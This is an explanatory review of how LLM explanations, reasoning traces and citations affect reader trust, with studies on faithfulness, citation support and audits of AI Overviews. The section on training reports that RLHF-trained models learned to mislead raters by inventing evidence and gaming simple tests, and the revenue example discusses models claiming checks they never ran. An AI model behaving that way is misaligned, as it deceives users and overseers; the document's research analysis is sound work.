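# Explainability and Persuasiveness in Language Model Outputs: Tracing Statements to Sources and Checks

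## What persuades a reader and what lets a reviewer check

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Products built on such models answer questions, summarise documents and write software. Their output is usually fluent and often includes things that look like evidence, such as a citation in brackets, some lines of reasoning, or a remark that the system has double-checked a figure.

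All of that can make a reader believe a statement, but it may not help the reader find out where the statement came from or whether it was ever tested. The difference is hard to see from the text alone. A citation that doesn't support its claim looks like a good one until somebody opens the document, and a sentence reporting a check can read the same whether or not the check took place. Knowing how an answer is produced and what each step leaves behind helps show what a reader could rely on instead.

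### How a system arrives at an answer

Training adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers that determine its predictions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces today's text generators to training on next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. This training also stores a good deal of factual knowledge in the weights. Researchers call this store parametric memory, because the weights are the model's parameters. A model can produce a company's revenue from parametric memory alone, but no label shows which training text the figure came from.

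Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a second store that people can open and read. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced it partly so that people could inspect and update the knowledge a model draws on. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. When a question comes in, the system turns that into a vector as well, scores the passages by how well the two vectors match, and keeps the best few. It then joins a passage to the question and passes both to the model. In one version of their system the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is roughly

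p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages *z*. The first factor is the retriever's score for a passage. The second is the probability that the model writes *y* with that passage in its input, and this factor depends on the weights as well as on the passage. Nothing in the finished text shows how much each contributed. Lewis and colleagues give a nice illustration. When their system wrote a quiz clue that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, one document weighed heavily in the choice of the word "Sun", and after that no document stood out. The weights apparently held enough to finish the title.

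The term RAG now covers any system that fetches documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. Some developers are instead training retrieved knowledge into parameters. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method in which a model with retrieved evidence in its input acts as a teacher, and training distils its predictions into an added parametric memory. This avoids searching at answer time, but it leaves no fetched document for a reader to open.

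A model can also use other software to search the web, query a database or divide one number by another. It writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. A system that makes many tool calls in sequence to finish a task is an agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) separates an agent's configuration, such as the list of tools it may call, from the record of a run. Only the record shows what the agent did, so a calculator on the list is not evidence that the agent used it.

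Many current models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, which spends more computation on the question. The model produces the trace token by token, as it does all its output, even though the trace reads like somebody thinking aloud. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) borrow Advait Sarkar's argument that a model explains its output through the same process that produced it, without access to information about that process. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats traces as one form of explanation, alongside highlighted input words and free-text reasons, and warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model decided.

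Then comes the final answer, with whatever citations and assurances it contains.

| Stage | Record it can leave | Who writes the record |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Name and version of the model; nothing about the single answer | The developer or operator |
| Retrieval | The search query and the list of fetched passages | Often the model for the query; the retrieval software for the list |
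| Tool call | The request and the result | The model for the request; the tool or surrounding software for the result |
| Reasoning trace | The text of the trace | The model |
| Final answer | The statement, its citations, any report of a check | Usually the model |

A reader normally sees the last row and perhaps some of the row above it. The lists and results that other software wrote stay with the operator, who might not keep them. Zhao argues that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. By that standard, the most visible parts of an answer are the weakest evidence of how the system arrived at it.

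### Four properties of an answer and its explanation

Persuasiveness, which the research literature often calls "plausibility", is how strongly a text or explanation moves a reader to accept a statement, whether or not it is true. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating the two and that this was dangerous. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had earlier contrasted "descriptive" explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their form allows, with "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that match to suit the reader. Persuasive explanations have honest uses. A decision tree forty levels deep may describe a model well but be too deep for anyone to use,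 so a researcher prunes it to ten levels. But when researchers score explanations by how well people respond to them, methods can score higher while becoming less faithful to the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so human ratings measure persuasiveness instead. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, rely on them, and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with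 how the system reached its output.

Faithfulness and persuasiveness are both matters of degree. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect any method to depart from the model on some inputs. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Persuasiveness varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary in a diagnosis may convince a layperson, while a doctor spots the bad reasoning under it.

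A cited text supports a statement if the text, read on its own, backs it. A reviewer can judge this by reading the text and the statement, without knowing anything about the model.

Reviewability is the degree to which a competent person who was not present can follow and test how a system reached a statement. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, developed the idea for automated decisions about people, such as who gets credit or welfare. They took it from English administrative law, where courts mostly leave aside whether an official's decision was the right one and examine the process behind it. A reviewable process, on their account, keeps records that are relevant to the person reviewing, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They include proportion because an operator can hide things by disclosing too much. Ten thousand lines of raw log may contain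 the one that matters, and a reviewer with an afternoon to spare will not find it. (Auditors and other professions have their own standards for what a reviewer needs.)

It's easy to assume that these properties travel together, so here is one case for each way they can part.

Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, combined, show how an explanation can be convincing but unfaithful. A judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a paragraph of reasons written by a separate component that was trained on people's explanations. The reasons may be sensible and well put yet have no connection with the prediction. If the judge takes them for the program's reasoning, legal consequences follow from a process nobody has described.

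An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. Somebody asks a model by what percentage a rent rose when it went from 800 to 1,000. The model answers 20% and explains that it divided the increase of 200 by the new rent of 1,000. The right answer is 25%. If the model really did calculate its answer this way, the explanation is faithful, and it's useful because it shows the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg object to grading faithfulness against correct answers because people need explanations of a model's errors at least as much as of its successes.

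A statement can be correct but impossible to review. Suppose a system correctly reports that a warehouse holds 3,100 units, but nobody keeps the database query or its result, and the stock has changed by the time a reviewer asks. The reviewer can neither confirm the number nor fault it. Asking the system for its reasons at this point doesn't help much. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that a reader cannot tell an accurate record written after the event from a rationalisation. He also describes the opposite case, a good record of a wrong decision, which lets a reviewer find the error.

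### The revenue example

In an invented example, a company's annual report, document A, gives revenue of 480 million in 2024 and 540 million in 2025. Somebody asks a system how revenue changed, and it answers: "Revenue grew 12.5% in 2025 [A]. I recomputed this figure."

The arithmetic is (540 − 480) / 480 = 60 / 480 = 0.125, so the figure is right. The answer is also persuasive. It has a decimal place, a source and an assurance. A careful reader could still ask four things about it:

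1. Does A support the statement?
2. Did A lead the model to it?
3. Did the recomputation run?
4. Would the recomputation have exposed an error?

Anyone with a copy of A can determine whether it supports the statement. The figure 12.5 doesn't have to appear in the report, because a reader can get it by dividing one number in the report by another. Even if A supports the statement, A could still be wrong, because the company may have misstated its revenue.

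Reading A more closely won't show whether A led the model to the figure, because that depends on what happened inside the system. The training data may have contained a news story about the company's results, so that the model produced 12.5% from parametric memory and then put "[A]" beside it. Attaching a citation or a reason to an answer reached in another way is called post-rationalization. A stricter standard, citation faithfulness, requires that the source both support the answer and causally influence it. This matters even when the figure is correct. If the company had restated its 2024 revenue in A as 500 million, growth would be 40 / 500, or 8%, but a system that answers from memory could still write 12.5% with the same citation.

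A model can write "I recomputed this figure" whether or not it did so. It may have called a calculator, in which case other software made an entry, or it may have done nothing. The reasoning trace may also contain a line such as "60 / 480 = 0.125", but the model may have worked out the figure by writing that line or written the line to fit a result it already had. As Brandes points out about records of decisions in general, a procedure that reads only the record gives the same verdict on a true record and on a false one of the same form. To find out whether the calculation ran, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the sentence, such as the calculator's own entry.

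Suppose the recomputation did run. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that a test of an explanation be able to refute it, and the same condition applies to checks on arithmetic. If the model had misread A and copied 450 for 2024 where the report has 480, its draft answer would be 90 / 450, or 20%. A recomputation from the copied numbers would catch a slip in the division, but it would return 20% again and miss the misreading. A recomputation that fetched both figures from A again would catch either mistake, though not a misprint in A itself. Whether the check is adequate therefore depends on which error it is meant to catch. One way to find out what a check detects is to plant errors and count how many it finds. Software testers call this mutation analysis, and Brandes applies it to decision records.

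Now keep A and the answer exactly as they are and vary only what happened beforehand.

| What happened before the answer appeared | A supports it | A led to it | Recomputation ran | It could expose a misread figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The figure came from training data; the model added "[A]" and called no tool | Yes | No | No | Nothing ran |
| With A in its input, the model produced the figure directly and called no tool | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing ran |
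| The figure came from training data; a calculator then took both revenues from A and agreed | Yes | No, though A could have overturned it | Yes | Yes |
| The model copied both revenues from A, and a calculator worked twice from the copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Support holds in every row, but it doesn't determine the other columns. Those columns don't determine support either. In the misreading case, A led the model to its 20% and the recomputation ran, yet A does not support the statement. An operator may also have built a recomputation tool that would catch a misread figure every time, but the model may not have called it.

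How far down the list someone needs to go depends on how they will use the answer. A reader who needs only this growth rate can open A, do the division and skip the rest. A reviewer deciding whether to rely on the system for the next hundred annual reports needs to go further, because one correct figure is compatible with all four rows of the table, and a system that works as in the first row will eventually cite a report that contradicts its answer.

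## How explanations and citations change readers' judgements

Most people who get an answer like the one about revenue won't open document A or ask for the calculator's log entry before deciding whether to believe it. Experiments on that decision measure how often readers accept a system's answers and how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones, two measures that are easy to confuse.

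A reader might see 100 growth figures, 50 of them wrong, and accept 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. With an explanation added to each figure, she might accept 40 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. She now accepts 70 figures instead of 50, but she is no better at telling right figures from wrong ones. The gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong figures is still 20 percentage points, and she still judges 60 of the 100 figures correctly.

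If the system had been right 80 times out of 100, the same change in her habits would have raised her score from 60 to 72. She would have seemed a better judge, even though the explanations had only made her more likely to accept the system's answers. A reader's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the two acceptance rates and the system's own error rate.

### Explanations of exam answers

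Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both rates on problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an argument in physics, chemistry or mathematics but would mostly struggle to solve such problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a reasoning trace. Participants received three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

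The study had five conditions with 25 people in each. One group saw only the problem and R1's answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth read a one-sided explanation from a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. The last group read V3's arguments both for and against the answer.

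The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from the published figures. People who saw the trace accepted 64.5% of all answers, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, so 27% of all answers were both wrong and accepted. Since half of all answers were wrong, people accepted 54% of the wrong ones. Another table in the paper gives the rates directly, and they match this calculation.

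| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Traces did better in Palod and colleagues' results than their abstract suggests. In the abstract, they call traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative" and describe the two-sided version as the only one that really helped people distinguish right from wrong. But people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about the same share of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates was as wide for traces as for two-sided arguments. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered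 acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points, and it raised acceptance of right answers by more. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased it significantly over that baseline.

The results section contains no significance tests, and the groups are small. Each condition yielded about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the two-sided arguments' advantage over the bare answer comes to about seven judgements. With samples this small, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points in either direction. This estimate assumes the judgements are independent, but each person made four, so the real margin is probably wider. The trace's effect on right answers, about 15 points, is only just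 larger than a margin calculated the same way. The two-sided format looks promising, but the experiment can't establish that it works.

The researchers also asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the traces. Yet V3 wrote the one-sided explanations and had no part in producing the answers, whereas R1 wrote the traces on the way to its answers, though such traces may not closely match the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg warned of this problem when they argued that people's ratings of an explanation measure its persuasiveness rather than its faithfulness.

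Whether people found a trace helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they didn't. Palod and colleagues caution against treating the higher accuracy as a benefit of bad explanations. Confusing traces often accompanied wrong answers, so people who distrusted those traces tended to be right.

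### When the wording becomes more persuasive

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) preregistered the prediction that more persuasive explanations would sway people more, then tested it on 320 participants. Each participant saw facts about a person and predicted either whether that person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. All participants also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67 to 76% of cases. Some saw only this prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

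People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it was shown alone. Persuasive explanations did not increase this reliance further, and it seemed to taper off with the most extreme ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not change detectably in any condition (p = 0.44).

It is slightly odd that people relied on the system more but were no more accurate, because following a system that is usually right ought to help. Marusich and colleagues analysed right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the extra reliance was on the wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is more a lead for another experiment than a finding. The pattern is the opposite of that in the exam study's trace condition, where the extra acceptance was of right answers.

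The tasks may explain some of this. A wrong solution to an integral contains a wrong step, which a reader who can follow the algebra may notice. A wrong prediction that a student will pass a class may contain no such step. If the student studied ten hours a week and had never failed a class, an explanation of why he would pass can be sensible even though he failed, and nothing the reader can see would reveal the mistake.

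### Arguments on both sides

The exam study gives some support to showing people a case for and against an answer, but Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found a less welcome result in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, one about social situations and one about everyday knowledge. For each question, they picked the right answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o argue for and against each. People then rated how likely each answer was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these ratings with those from an earlier study in which people had seen no arguments.

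Presenting arguments on both sides mostly made people doubt right answers. On the social questions, right answers averaged 4.11 and wrong ones 2.34 without arguments. With arguments on both sides, the averages were 3.36 and 2.39, so the gap shrank from 1.77 points to 0.97. On the everyday questions, the gap shrank from 1.94 to 1.46.

One-sided arguments in favour of an answer also narrowed the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers. As one would expect, they raised ratings of wrong answers, by almost half a point, but they also lowered ratings of right answers, by 0.26 points on one test and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to say no more than necessary. A listener who hears someone argue that a dropped glass might plausibly break may therefore start to suspect that the glass is unusual.

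I think the likeliest reason two-sided arguments seemed to help with exam problems and hurt with common sense is what people knew beforehand.

People rating everyday situations start with good judgement, which extra arguments can only make worse, whereas people facing an exam problem they can't solve start close to guessing. The exam study has suggestive evidence of this difference, but only from small subgroups. Participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with two-sided arguments. Among those who might have solved the problem given time, the figures were 47.4% and 64%.

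The quality of the case against an answer may also affect readers' judgements. In a sample item from the exam study, V3 had to argue against R1's correct evaluation of an integral. It could only list slips that somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, and a careful reader could notice that it had not found an actual mistake. In the common-sense study, GPT-4o argued that a bedroom was an unlikely place to listen to the radio in private because many people share one. That is true of some bedrooms, and a reader cannot check the argument by calculation.

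The two studies also collected different kinds of judgement. Ratings of 4.1 and 3.4 are both on the likely side of the scale, so a person whose rating fell might still have given the same yes-or-no verdict.

### Citations that few people open

A citation, unlike an argument, gives readers a way to check a claim. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested how citations affect trust when people are free to ignore them. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot any ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one citation or five. Of those shown citations, some people got relevant links, while others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

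People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that even random citations raised trust compared with no citations.

The software found the relevant citations by putting ChatGPT's finished answer into a web search and attaching the top results, so none of those pages could have influenced the answer. By the definition in the previous section, every citation in the experiment was a post-rationalization, and people could not tell.

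People checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, just under 10%, even though hovering over the citation number revealed the web address. Those who checked gave lower ratings. Because people chose when to check, this doesn't show that checking reduced trust, though the abstract could suggest it by describing a decrease in trust when people checked. People who already doubt an answer may check more, as the researchers' theory predicts. Someone who checks and finds a link about an unrelated subject also has a good reason to become doubtful.

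The study also can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake, because it recorded trust but not whether each answer was right. If nearly all the answers were correct, trusting them more did no harm during the study, but it would be a bad habit to bring to a product whose citations often fail to support its statements.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) examined reliance on right and wrong answers separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did inconsistencies (places where an explanation contradicted itself). Contradictions are useful because readers can spot them without knowing the subject.

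Sources therefore seem to have helped people in that experiment but only reassured them in Ding's. Part of the difference is that Kim and colleagues had checked that their sources contained correct information. Anyone who opens an accurate source can catch the error in a wrong answer, but people clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28% of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, suspect that people relied partly on the reputation of the linked sites instead of reading them.

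### Evidence within reach

Warren and colleagues studied what people do when evidence takes almost no effort to open. They gave 208 people eight claims of the kind fact-checkers handle, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and gave its level of certainty, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Two evidence documents were hidden behind boxes on the same screen, one click away. People then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

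This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Overall, participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a gap of almost 38 points. The widest gap in the exam study was 21 points.

Explanations made no detectable difference to how often people used the AI's verdict (p = 0.164). One group read why the system had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third got only the verdict and the certainty score. All three had gaps between 36 and 40 points. But fewer people opened every document when they had an explanation (55% and 57% in the two groups, compared with 83% of those without one). Some people apparently treated the explanation as a summary and skipped some of the documents, but their judgements were no worse for it in this experiment.

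Everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence, so it can't establish that accessible evidence prevents overreliance. Comparisons with other studies are loose because the claims, participants and answer choices all differed. "Do more research" is also an easier answer to choose than "the AI is wrong".

The researchers also encouraged participants to work carefully. They removed the sources' names and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants spent about half an hour on eight claims and had nothing else to do. Someone looking up a fact during a working day may behave more like the people in Ding's study, who typed in ten questions of their own and had no stake in the answers.

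Even these diligent readers used shortcuts. Without source names, several took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. The explanations quoted the documents, so participants could easily compare the two, and some reported catching the AI's errors that way. Readers would find it much harder to notice that an explanation had quoted selectively from a forty-page report.

These differences in design partly explain why findings about explanations seem to conflict. When people can't check anything, as in the exam and prediction studies, they have little besides the explanation to judge by, and it tends to increase acceptance. When the evidence is on the screen, they can rely on that instead, which is a better basis for judgement. When they already know the answer, an explanation may only hinder them.

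### How training can reward persuasiveness

Training can make language models more persuasive. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

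The trouble is that people can only approve of what looks right to them. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p*, raters approve of right answers at a rate *a*, and they approve of wrong answers at a rate *b*. The model's average approval is then

approval = p · a + (1 − p) · b

Training can increase this by making the model right more often, as intended, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which increases *b*. The size of each effect depends on the raters. One more point of correctness adds *a* − *b* points, so if raters can hardly tell right from wrong, improving correctness adds very little.

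The exam study's figures illustrate the difference in scale, although its participants' judgements were not used to train a model. When participants saw only the answer, *a* was 0.604, *b* was 0.542 and *p* was 0.5. At those values, making the model right ten percentage points more often would add about 0.6 points of approval, while making its wrong answers ten points more convincing would add 5. Training that rewards approval would therefore favour the second change much more strongly.

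In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems, and paid people to judge the answers within a few minutes. After training, people approved of more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people passed wrong answers as correct rose by 24% on the passages and 18% on the programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead, but they had learned, for example, to select or invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests a rater was likely to try.

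The models were small even then, and the raters had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. Better tools for raters would lower *b* and so narrow the difference between the two routes.

Palod and colleagues suspect that training on raters' approval is also why people liked the one-sided explanations so much. They didn't test this, and a simpler possible reason is that V3 had instructions to argue that the answer was right. They also cite a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*. A sycophantic model agrees with the user at the expense of being correct. The study is related evidence, but it concerns training for warmth rather than training on raters' approval.

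### Persuasion by volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far conversations with 19 language models, covering 707 political issues, moved people's opinions. It also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring the message to the person.

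The models persuaded people with information, and the most persuasive conversations were dense with factual claims. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones, since a model that has to produce many facts in a short conversation may run out of accurate ones. Either way, listeners can't check two dozen claims while chatting, even though each one looks checkable.

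*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), which found that language models influenced political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and debaters. Those results concern persuasion, not whether people ended up with better beliefs.

### Learning whom to trust

People who use the same system every day might learn when to doubt it, and most of the experiments above would not have detected that. Jones and colleagues tested this. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest,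 and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's own answer.

The students learned something from the model's record. It persuaded them 95% of the time when it had always been right, and 61% of the time when it had been wrong all four times. But 61% is still high for a model with that record, and well above the roughly 40% that the researchers would expect from chance. They had picked a question each student was unsure about, which made persuasion easier. The model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. Students' accuracy on that last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

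When Jones and colleagues removed the feedback, the learning disappeared. A consistently wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time, and a consistently right one 38%. With feedback, the overall figures were 21% for the wrong model and 67% for the right one. The researchers had expected people to notice indirect signs, such as an adviser contradicting itself or insisting on something they knew to be false, but these apparently weren't enough.

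Marusich and colleagues also told participants after every decision whether they had been right, but participants still followed more wrong predictions when the predictions came with explanations. So feedback doesn't guarantee good judgement. It may help people more when an adviser is always wrong than when the adviser is wrong a quarter of the time for no visible reason.

Outside experiments, feedback on an answer tends to be slow or missing. People mostly ask about things they don't know, and the harm from bad financial advice might take years to appear. When a factual statement has a citation, opening the source is the closest a reader can get to immediate feedback, and it only works if the source is relevant to the statement.

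## Whether the cited source supports the statement

Opening a source only helps a reader if the source supports the statement. Researchers have checked whether cited pages do so for more than 100,000 statements from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above search results. Within one year, their estimates of how often the pages support the statements ranged from 47% to 89%. Differences in the questions they asked probably explain part of this range, and differences in how they scored the answers explain much of the rest.

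### How a citation gets attached

A system can write its answer first and look for sources afterwards. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested this while building ALCE, a benchmark of questions and scoring rules for text with citations. ChatGPT answered from what it had learned in training, and search software then attached the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each sentence. These answers scored 38.3 for correctness, close to the 40.4 for answers written after reading passages. But the cited passages supported only 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT read the passages first.

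If software searches for a source after the model writes its answer, the source is guaranteed to exist, because it comes from a real collection, but it may not support the statement. The search looks for similar text, and a passage about revenue falling by 12.5% is very similar to a sentence about revenue rising by 12.5%. If the model's answer was wrong, there may be no supporting passage, and the software will attach the closest match anyway.

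Alternatively, the system retrieves documents first and the model cites them as it writes. The 73.6% came from this design, with five passages in the model's input. If the model picks from a numbered list and the software fills in the address, the software can guarantee that every citation points to a document it fetched. A model that types out web addresses itself can invent one. Even with a numbered list, the model can cite a real document for a claim the document doesn't make. Gao and colleagues raised the 73.6% to 84.8% by having ChatGPT write four answers and keeping the one with the best-supported sentences. The same program selected the answers and scored the results, which biases the score in the method's favor, but human judges also found the citations better.

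A stricter design selects quotations first and composes the answer from them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) mentions a related commercial feature, Anthropic's Citations API, which returns the exact position of the cited text in the source document. Software can compare a quotation with the document letter by letter, so a reader can be sure the words are there. The sentence built on the quotation still needs checking. Suppose a report says "revenue grew 12.5%, all of it from the purchase of a rival". A system could quote the first three words accurately, then wrongly claim that the company's existing shops sold more.

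Shortening evidence to excerpts can reduce support for a statement, even when the excerpts are quoted accurately. In another ALCE trial, ChatGPT picked out excerpts from the retrieved passages, which let ten passages fit in the input instead of five. Support fell to 65.3%. The model didn't have to use the excerpts' exact wording in its answer, so this isn't a full test of composing from quotations.

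### How researchers score support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard called "attributable to identified sources" and a two-stage procedure for people to apply it. A statement meets the standard if it is true on the basis of the identified source alone, so even a true statement fails if its source doesn't support it. A rough test is to put "according to this source" in front of the statement and ask whether the result is true.

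Before applying the standard, researchers usually split an answer into claims, because one sentence can contain several. "Revenue rose to 540 million after the company opened 12 shops" contains a revenue figure, a number of shops and an order of events, and a source might support only the first. A person or a program then compares each claim with the cited text. The program may be an entailment classifier, which is a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, or a general language model instructed to judge. Earlier studies, including one by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), used human judges, an approach Gao and colleagues considered expensive and hard to reproduce.

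ALCE treats each sentence as one statement and uses an entailment classifier. Write φ(text, *s*) = 1 if the classifier finds that the text supports statement *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark has two scores for citations:

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements with enough support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it scores 0.
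- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that do some work. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if the passage alone does not support *s* and the remaining cited passages support *s* without it.

Here is an invented four-sentence answer about the company from the revenue example. Passage P gives revenue of 480 million and 540 million, passage Q says the company opened 12 shops in 2025, and passage R describes the chairman's pay.

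| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose from 480 million to 540 million. | P | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| The company opened 12 shops in 2025. | Q and R | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| The new shops caused most of the growth. | P and Q | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Analysts expect more growth next year. | Nothing | 0 | None to count |

Recall is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2/4. Precision is the number of citations that count divided by all the citations, so it is (1 + 1 + 0) / (1 + 2 + 2) = 2/5.

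The third sentence is the most likely to mislead readers. Both passages are real and on the right subject, and a reader who skims them will find revenue and shops in both the sentence and the sources, but neither passage gives the cause of the growth. The fourth sentence lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, so a system can protect its precision by citing only when its confidence is high.

Two passages can also support a statement jointly. If one report gave the 2024 revenue and another gave the 2025 revenue, neither alone would establish the growth rate, but removing either would leave it unsupported, so both citations would count. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the rule, which treats a passage that supports part of a statement as irrelevant when the other cited passages already support the whole statement.

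An answer can score high on both measures without being useful. A system that copied the first passage it retrieved and cited it would get almost perfect citation scores, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness.

### What audits of deployed systems found

In the newest audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with physician-written grading rules. Google returned an Overview for 96.4% of the questions. A classifier called HallOumi compared 12,175 cited statements with their cited pages and classified 47.1% as supported.

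HallOumi turned out to be stricter than people. On a sample of 100 statements, human coders found support for 67 and HallOumi for 54. The published counts imply that it recognised 51 of the 67 (76.1%) and wrongly passed 3 of the other 33 (9.1%). If π is the true share of supported statements, a classifier with those error rates should report

0.761 π + 0.091 (1 − π) = 0.471

and solving for π gives 0.567, the corrected figure in the paper. A hundred statements are a thin basis for a correction, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%.

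Even the corrected figure covers only statements with a citation. Another 4,996 factual statements had none. ALCE's recall would count those as failures, which lowers support to about 40% of the factual statements the researchers could score. There were no citations in 17.6% of the Overviews on high-risk questions and 6.4% of those on low-risk ones, though this pattern was weaker when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at shorter questions. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared three products on mental health questions and found no citations in 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 7.1% of Google's and 0.3% of Perplexity's.

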